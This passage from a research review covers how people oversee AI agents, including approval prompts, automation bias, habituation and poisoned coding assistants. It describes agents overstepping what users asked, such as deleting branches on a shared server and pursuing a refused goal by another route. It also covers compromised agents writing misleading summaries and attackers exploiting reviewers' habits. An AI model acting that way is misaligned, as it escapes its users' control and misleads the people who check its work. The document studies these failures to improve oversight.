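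Most of the work came afterwards and was laborious. Developers found unfamiliar code slower to read than their own, and whenever the agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. To cope, they used four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | How an attack could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by its plan | The agent did what it planned | The agent reads hostile text after it has made the plan |
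| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests cover everything that matters | The attacker's addition does not break any test |
| Skim the output, explanations and summaries | A serious problem will stand out | A compromised agent writes a misleading summary |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | The agent knows more than the developer | The developer can't recognise the fault |

The developers were mostly describing ordinary mistakes, so the last column is an inference about attacks. The shortcuts are often sensible against ordinary mistakes. One developer said that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Another pointed out that tests can replace reading only if people take full responsibility for the tests. The researchers call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and argue that people aim for good-enough oversight because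 complete awareness of an agent's work is unrealistic.

Some developers did match their checking to the stakes. One let an agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Another, who wrote code for a larger system that colleagues depended on, read and approved every line. These cases are the best sign in the field evidence that people check less for good reasons. But they come from a few self-selected experts, and each person was interviewed only once, so the interviews can't show whether the careful developers stay careful.

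### Trust by necessity

The cost-benefit account works least well when users can't judge the work. One developer in the interviews said that when an agent used a library they had never worked with, "I usually will have to trust the model." The researchers call this "trust by necessity". Another of their examples is the developer who shipped a feature in Go. Both accepted the work because they didn't know enough to check it.

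Under the formula, they should accept it too. If a one-minute check finds only 5% of the faults, and finding one still saves five hours, checking saves time overall only if more than 1 in 15 pieces of work is faulty. A user who knows little would find few of the faults by checking, so they have reason to stop long before an expert would, even if the agent is just as likely to be wrong.

But the formula compares only two choices, checking the work oneself and accepting it. The developer could also ask a colleague who knows the library, learn enough to judge the code, or not give the agent that job. These options take more than a minute and may seem impractical in a busy week. Still, when a fault could be serious, a user whose own check is nearly worthless has a reason to find a better one.

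One developer's easier solution was to give the same request to two different agents and trust the result more if they agreed. This should help when the agents make unrelated mistakes, but if both read the same poisoned web page, they could agree on the attacker's answer.

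## Whether approval prompts catch dangerous actions

An approval prompt lets the user stop a harmful action, such as the mail agent forwarding a contract to a stranger, before it happens. But the prompt only helps if the user reads it, understands what the action would do, and realises they never asked for it.

### What a prompt shows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products whose approval prompts give no context for the action, which leaves the user "essentially guessing". Other prompts are much more informative. A coding agent may show every changed line when it edits a file, or list its planned steps in ordinary language. But most prompts in commercial products ask about a single command and show only that command, on one line.

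A command is precise, but its effect often depends on things the user can't see. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect on the user's files clear. Some reports must involve both problems, since these add up to more than 105.

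The user may also need to know things about their own situation that don't appear in the command. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project, and the agent set out to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the running job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. Both actions closely resemble the request, so a user would have to check exactly which branches or job the agent had selected to notice a problem.

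Users have to judge approval prompts in the middle of other work. Wu and colleagues point out that the same developer has to judge both a coding agent's code and its actions during a single task. These examples involve an overeager agent, but an attacker may also make a compromised agent describe a harmful action misleadingly, and then even reading the prompt carefully may not help.

### Habituation before agents

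Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Security researchers suspected it long before agents existed, partly because of how people treated permission screens on their phones. Android used to show a list of permissions before each app was installed. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them.

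Three of the ten who knew about the permissions volunteered that they used to look at them but had stopped, which fits habituation. Habituation doesn't explain the ten who had never noticed the permissions, because they had no earlier response that could weaken. Looking might not have helped much anyway, since only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The scoring was strict, though, and about half of all answers were at least partly right.

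In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. About a third of these warnings listed a permission that the researchers had told the students to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos. They had passed a quiz on these permissions beforehand.

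The students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, the rate fell to 55%, compared with 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Nothing bad happened to students who accepted a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. But both groups could have learned this, so it cannot easily explain why refusals fell further among students whose warnings always looked the same.

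The same team also tracked people's eye movements and brain activity as they viewed warnings over five days. Attention declined over the week and partly recovered between days. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, and suggests that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A user who dismisses dozens of harmless messages a day may therefore also be quicker to dismiss an agent's approval prompts.

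### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier that screens actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

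The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both stopped the command in the other 137 cases where either did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
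| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, and behaved as they did in the study, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

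This finding may depend on which commands Anthropic used. The company doesn't report how many different ones there were, and if a few account for most of the 116 misses, another selection could give quite different results.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like habituation, but it explains only a small part of the failure. If all testers had refused at the early rate, they would have refused about 179 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143. Most testers approved a dangerous command before they had much time to tire of prompts. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, not understood the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

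Part of the decline may also come from differences between the testers. If the dangerous prompt appeared after a set amount of time, for example, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the prompt, so it is hard to say how much the repetition itself mattered.

### How far the result applies

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they could reasonably have assumed that a destructive command would do no real damage. They might well be more careful on their own computers. The students in Vance and colleagues' study, who used their own phones and knew which permissions to refuse, still refused most risky apps after three weeks. On the other hand, the commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a harmful command look ordinary.

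Anthropic was also reporting on its own product in the post that announced auto mode as the default. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed the next day that constantly asking users for confirmation does not lead to safe behaviour. But he noted that the classifier had missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an outside stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

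The study's most important omission is how often the classifier would have blocked safe commands, since a useless classifier that blocked everything would also catch every dangerous command. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The 0.4% can't simply be paired with the 89%, because the earlier evaluation used different data and an earlier version of the system.

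The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This makes it harder for a compromised agent to persuade the classifier to approve an action. A fast filter first flags anything doubtful, and a slower step reasons about the flagged actions. The filter alone would wrongly block 8.5% of safe actions. The slower step removes most of these false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

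In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users should be better at judging consent, because they know what they meant. The experiment with 1,053 testers could not show this advantage if its commands were dangerous whatever the tester had asked for. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

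Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because they work on more sensitive systems.

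Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test agents against prompt injections. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The effect of automated review was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automated reviewer screened its actions, a reduction of roughly two-thirds.

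### What a 97% approval rate can show

Many Claude Code users may well approve prompts by reflex, as Anthropic suggests, but their 97% approval rate is poor evidence for it. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous and the rest are fine. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, like the testers in the experiment, would approve 99.99%. Their approval rates would be almost the same, even though the second reviewer would let most of the dangerous prompts through. To measure carelessness, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous, which is why the planted commands are useful.

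Users reject 39% of plans, but even an attentive user should reject more plans than commands. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in terms the user understands, and rejecting one wastes little work when the agent can revise it before starting. A single command is usually one step in work the user has already agreed to. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't show how many commands users should have refused.

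Users' settings are a clearer sign that many think the prompts aren't worth answering. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows anything run with Python lets the agent run any Python program. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the product to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

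A narrow rule for a harmless command is a sensible way to save time, and may leave the user with more attention for the remaining prompts. A broad rule saves more time but also removes the prompts for dangerous commands. These rules also make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because it leaves out every action the user had already told the agent not to ask about.

### Rules that users write in advance

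If people answer prompts badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

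One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model let eight routine actions through and asked the participant about the other ten. The last group began by setting one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule, participants chose whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask first or must never do it. Yan preregistered the main predictions and analyses.

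| | Approved every action (34 people) | A model screened actions (44) | Wrote rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The participants who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

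Some of these rules are understandable, because a ban on spending money would also have stopped the agent from booking the ride to the airport. A ban on accessing private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The participants did not know in advance which actions the agent would attempt, so keeping the decision open may have seemed safer.

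It is less clear why people who had written rules approved so much when the agent asked. The prompts they saw depended on their rules, so their approval rate can't be fairly compared with those of other groups. But the difference remains when every overreach action is counted, including those the rules decided automatically. In this group, 60% went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already set their limits and treated the remaining prompts as a formality, but Yan's data can't confirm this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much overreach they stopped.

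The difference from approving every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for testing several hypotheses, but the difference from the screening model did not. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment. Among the first 94 participants, whom Yan assigned at random, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, so the later recruits do not seem to have produced the result.

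The screening model had sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so every failure in that group happened because a participant approved the action. This is a problem for any system that detects a doubtful action and then leaves the decision to the user. Claude Code's auto mode partly avoids this problem by blocking the action first and asking the user mainly when the agent cannot find another way.

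People who answered every prompt in Yan's study blocked 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions of each action, had no task besides supervising the agent, and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which concerned overreach. The comparison suggests that people can judge prompts much better than Anthropic's figure implies when conditions are this favourable, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell which condition matters most.

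Approving an action in Yan's study wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. In the group that answered every prompt, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Some people may also have decided they wanted the $12 travel insurance after all. But some approvals are harder to explain as settled preferences. Before the task, rule-writers had said the agent should never take certain actions, yet they approved 24 of its 56 later requests to take them.

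### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software professionals and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

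About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Focusing on riskier requests is a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on recognising those requests at a glance. A prompt to run a setup script would not stand out, even if the script contained dangerous commands.

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they skipped review altogether when work was due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver, and should not be treated as a stable preference. If a system uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking, it could turn a user's careless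 habit into a permanent rule.

After a user refuses an action, an agent may pursue the same goal another way. One interviewee turned down several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking but carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had set. Agents are often designed to look for alternatives, and this is usually helpful. But if an agent is compromised, the user may have to refuse several requests that serve the same harmful aim. Someone who refuses each harmful request 60% of the time, independently of the others, would refuse three in a row only about 22% of the time. In practice, the first refusal might make them more suspicious of the next request, but only if they recognise that both serve the same purpose.

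## How automation bias is tested in security work

Researchers who study automation bias usually plant errors themselves, because real attacks are rare and the people who miss them seldom find out. Participants do a realistic task with an aid that is right most of the time, and the researchers record what participants do when it is wrong. A cover story keeps participants from looking for the errors. A comparison group does the same task without the aid to show how many mistakes people would make anyway.

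The flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues largely followed this design, but the experimenters told participants the aid could fail. Security researchers usually have to hide more from participants, since someone who knows an attack is coming will look for it.

### Developers with a poisoned coding assistant

An attacker can poison a coding assistant by planting insecure examples in the material it learns from. The assistant then suggests insecure code when a request touches a particular subject, and works normally otherwise. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 30 professional developers from three companies would catch this.

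Ten participants used a poisoned code generator, which writes code from a description in English. Another ten used a poisoned completion tool, which suggests the next bit of code as the developer types. The remaining ten had neither tool but could search the internet. The researchers asked everyone to imagine building a real application that had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database and look up a website's address. They did not mention the poisoning or their interest in security.

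| Flaw in the finished code | Code generator | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9 from the poisoned suggestion) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database query that an attacker could manipulate | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| System command that an attacker could manipulate | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

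One developer without a tool did not finish the encryption task.

On the database task, nine of the ten developers with the code generator submitted the insecure query it suggested, but nine of the ten without a tool made the same kind of mistake, so the result is little evidence of automation bias. The generator's influence is much clearer for the encryption mode, where eight of its users chose the weak one, compared with one developer without a tool. The difference on the system command (seven against two) could still be chance because the groups are so small.

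No group had an unpoisoned assistant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using any assistant. Ordinary assistants also suggest insecure code. In an earlier test that Oh and colleagues cite, about 40% of the 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive scenarios had vulnerabilities.

Finished code is also an imperfect record of what people noticed. Eight developers without a tool wrote a safe system command by leaving a setting at its safe default, apparently without thinking about the danger. One developer with the generator tried to replace the fixed key with a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time, and accepted the fixed key. This developer appears in the results as having taken the poisoned suggestion, despite evidently having seen the problem.

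The completion tool's users accepted fewer poisoned suggestions, partly because they saw fewer of them. Most first looked for examples online, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in a complete piece of code. Their lower rate is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. An experiment can avoid this ambiguity by separately counting the people who saw the planted error.

Oh and colleagues had earlier surveyed 238 programmers, most of them students. About half said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, but only 12% said so of code generators. Yet the developers in the laboratory accepted far more poisoned code from the generator than from the completion tool. The comparison is loose because the survey and the experiment involved different people, but it is another case in which stated trust is a poor guide to reliance.

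### How the setting changes what people notice

Asking participants "Did you notice anything odd?" suggests to them that something odd happened. If the question comes between tasks, people will probably be more watchful in the next one. If it comes at the end, some will claim to have noticed things they recognise only in hindsight, while others will keep quiet out of embarrassment at having carried on. It is safer to record what people do, then ask an open question about how the task went, and mention the attack last. Researchers can ask the same questions of participants who faced no attack, since some of them will also report one.

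Participants may see through the cover story, especially those who know most about security. Twelve of the developers in the coding experiment worked in cybersecurity, and some of them sensed that the tasks were about security. This doesn't seem to have helped much, because none of the eight specialists who had a tool produced a secure encryption key. Several participants said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. Eight people are too few to show that expertise makes no difference, but the result suggests that suspecting the study's purpose is not enough to make rushed people work securely.

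A cover story can also make people more compliant. When a university researcher gives people an assistant and tells them to finish a task, they have some reason to think the researcher vouches for the assistant.

It is hard to tell whether participants in a study without real stakes are more or less careful than they would be at work. Oh and colleagues paid participants $12 for code that would not be used to protect real social security numbers, and they acknowledge that participants may have cared less about security than they would at work. But they also recorded participants' screens and voices, and people who know they are being watched may take more care than usual.

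Online studies also often exclude people who fail attention checks, which makes sense in a survey of opinions. In a study of attacks, it may exclude the people most likely to fall for one and make users look more vigilant than they are. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) recruited 600 people on two online platforms, sorted them by how attentively and honestly they answered, and compared how well the groups detected phishing emails. The same concern applies to surveys of people who use agents. Wu and colleagues discarded rushed answers from their survey of developers, but people who rush through a survey may also rush through approval prompts.

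### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A participant who reports every email as an attack will catch all the attacks, even if they cannot tell attacks from ordinary emails. To allow for this, researchers use signal detection theory, which compares the hit rate (the share of attacks that a person reports) with the false alarm rate (the share of attack-free items that they report as attacks).

The theory assumes that each item gives the person some degree of suspicion, that attacks arouse more of it on average, and that the person reports an item when suspicion passes a certain level. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for attacks and ordinary items, the distance between the two averages is

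*d'* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. The result, *d'*, measures sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell attacks from ordinary items. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart at all.

The level of suspicion at which a person decides to report is called the criterion:

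*c* = −½ × [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

A positive value means the person is reluctant to report, and a negative value means they report readily. In the invented example below, two groups catch the same share of attacks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks reported | 80% | 80% |
| Ordinary actions reported as attacks | 10% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |
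| Criterion (*c*) | 0.22 | −0.42 |

Group A is much better at recognising attacks. Group B catches as many only because it flags half of all sessions, which few people would tolerate in daily work. If every session in a study contained an attack, both groups would score 80% and appear equally good.

Low hit rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose 10% of users report an attack on their agent. If 10% of users in attack-free sessions also report one, *d'* is zero, and the users who reported the real attack were only generally suspicious. Users in this case lack the evidence or knowledge to tell an attack from normal work. If only 1 in 2,000 users in attack-free sessions reports an attack, *d'* is about 2.0. These users can recognise attacks almost as well as Group A but rarely report their doubts. An experiment needs attack-free trials to distinguish the two cases, because the hit rate is 10% in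 both.

### When attacks are rare

Experiments also tend to contain far more attacks than ordinary work does. A phishing test may show someone 160 emails, half of them malicious. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested how much the proportion of attacks matters, using a simulated clerical job in which each participant handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 per person).

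Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. Across the three rates, accuracy fell logarithmically, dropping by about the same amount each time attacks became rarer by the same factor. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". A better spam filter leaves fewer attacks for people to find, which makes people worse at finding the rest. They add that an attacker could create these conditions on purpose.

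Some decline is what we should expect from a sensible person. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report an email only if it looks more likely than not to be an attack. When attacks are rare, this takes much stronger evidence. If *p* is the share of emails that are attacks, and a missed attack counts the same as a false alarm, the best criterion is

*c* = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d'*

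The next table applies this to an imaginary person whose sensitivity is always 2. These are not Sawyer and Hancock's results.

| Share of emails that are attacks | Best criterion | Attacks caught | Ordinary emails reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The share of attacks this person catches falls from 62% to 10%, even though their eyesight, knowledge and effort never change. A drop in detection may therefore mean only that people have learned how rarely an alarm is justified, not that they have stopped paying attention.

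The best criterion is lower when a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad and 1% of emails are attacks, the best criterion is almost exactly zero. The same person should then catch 84% of attacks and report 16% of ordinary emails. In a batch of 300, that means about 47 false alarms to catch two or three attacks. A participant with nothing at stake has little reason to accept so many false alarms, so rare attacks and low stakes may together reduce detection in the laboratory.

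An agent's user probably encounters successful attacks less than 1% of the time. The earlier rough estimate for a mail agent was between 1 in 2,000 and about 1 in 118 messages. Such low rates are hard to reproduce in an experiment. If one email in 2,000 were an attack, about 86% of participants would see none in 300 emails. Even at 1%, each participant would see only three, so an individual's hit rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts avoided this problem by showing a single dangerous command to each of more than 1,000 testers. This keeps attacks rare for each person, but the researchers can measure detection only for the group.

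Security analysts watch streams of alerts in which attacks are rare. Sawyer, in *Cyber Vigilance*, reports that participants did worse on a cyber-defence monitoring task when signals were rarer and when events came faster. They also found the work mentally demanding. The speed of events matters for agents too, since an agent can make dozens of tool calls while its user reads one email.

These results concern attention to a stream of events, which is only part of automation bias. To test the rest, researchers could give analysts an AI that labels alerts as harmless or dangerous, have it label a few attacks as harmless, and compare the analysts with colleagues who judge the same alerts without the AI. The test would also need enough correctly labelled harmless alerts for the researchers to count false alarms.

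### Asking for an answer before the advice

Researchers can also test whether an aid misled someone by asking for the person's own answer first. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

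Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' background in AI by combining their factual knowledge, familiarity with the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know more are better at judging how far to trust it.

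This claim seems stronger than the measure can support, because the measure counts every change of answer, including a change from wrong to right. People who switch more often may be too deferential, or they may be better at recognising good advice. The paper's appendix has a more relevant result. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. So people who knew more about AI did use the advice more selectively, at least in this group. However, few participants were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

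The task was also unusual. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. Participants couldn't easily discover this, since the researchers promised feedback only on the practice rounds. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would average 2.5. Many therefore had little judgement of their own to abandon, and it is hard to call them biased for following advice when they would otherwise have guessed.

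### West Point cadets and the same aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time the researchers separated good advice from bad and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

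| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated share when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The estimates in the middle row adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. On either measure, bad advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The cadets also responded more to how the aid was described. Across human and AI advice, they switched in 8.5% of cases when the aid was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to a tested aid is sensible in general, but in this experiment the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

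Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, but admit that they can't prove it. The cadets were also far better at the task. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this, because five practice pictures give a rough measure of skill. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, whereas the cadets all attended one American academy and answered in 2025 for a small amount of course credit.

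AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in this analysis. Following wrong advice is a closer measure of automation bias than the one Horowitz and Kahn used, but the model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so the result neither supports nor refutes the curve they found.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people were much more inclined to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. The counts make this doubtful. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, so they would have received advice in roughly 1,580 easier rounds. The paper's figure of 1,592 is so close to this that it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's initial answer. Someone who was right, received matching advice and kept their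 answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

### Experts as their own comparison group

The aircraft experiments can't show how often people would change their minds without advice, because participants in the rounds without it couldn't revise their answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) compared each person's answers over a longer interval. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view.

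The experts did better overall with the AI. But the researchers found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert had been right alone and then went wrong after inaccurate advice. Time pressure didn't make these cases more frequent, but it made the errors larger. Because each expert had already done the task alone, the researchers could distinguish experts whom the AI had misled from those who couldn't have judged the image correctly anyway. However, experts sometimes judge the same image differently on a second look, and the study had no second unaided session, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency.

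Advice can also pull someone's judgement only part of the way, which a count of accepted errors would miss. Rosbach and colleagues describe a common measure of this called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an analyst rates an alert's danger at 20 out of 100, the AI says 80, and the analyst settles on 50. The weight given to the AI's advice is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.5. If the alert was harmless, the analyst moved only halfway toward a bad recommendation but still ended up too alarmed. In a related analysis of the pathology results, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

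### Confirming where a drone is

In all these experiments, participants could check the aid against separate, unaltered evidence, such as the picture of the aircraft. Research on hijacked drones is designed around such evidence. A drone finds its position from satellite signals, so an attacker who sends false signals can lead it off course while the operator's map still shows it on course. The drone's camera, however, still shows the ground below it.

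Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, built an interactive simulation to test whether operators could help detect a hacked drone by comparing its camera view with the map. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, studied when the system should ask operators to make this comparison. They modelled the problem as a game against an attacker who feeds the drone false data and tries to stay hidden, and ran experiments with people to learn how operators work out a location. Their game resembles the inspection game between an agent's user and an attacker, except that the system decides when the person should check.

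The operator of such a drone gets instructions from the system on what to compare and when, so they don't have to become suspicious on their own. Either answer may be correct, so researchers can count false alarms as well as hits. Success on this task would show that people can recognise an attack when someone directs them to the right evidence, but not that they would think to look for it themselves, as a user must when a mail agent leaves a deadline out of its summary.

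### From aids that advise to agents that act

The assistant in the coding experiment ran on CodeGen, a model with about 6 billion parameters that is primitive by current standards. It suggested short pieces of code, and the developer decided where each one went. A current coding agent can write a whole feature, run the tests and fix what fails before the developer reads anything, so the 2023 percentages are a poor estimate of how often developers would accept an attacker's code today. The finding that people judge suggested code mainly by whether it works is more likely to still apply, since programmers in a 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues also missed many defects that the supplied tests did not expose.

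The advice on aircraft didn't come from a particular AI model, so it can't become obsolete in the same way. But people's ideas about AI have changed since the public answered in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge hasn't changed enough to matter. That is hard to believe, because they also attribute part of the cadets' higher scores to wider exposure to AI since 2022.

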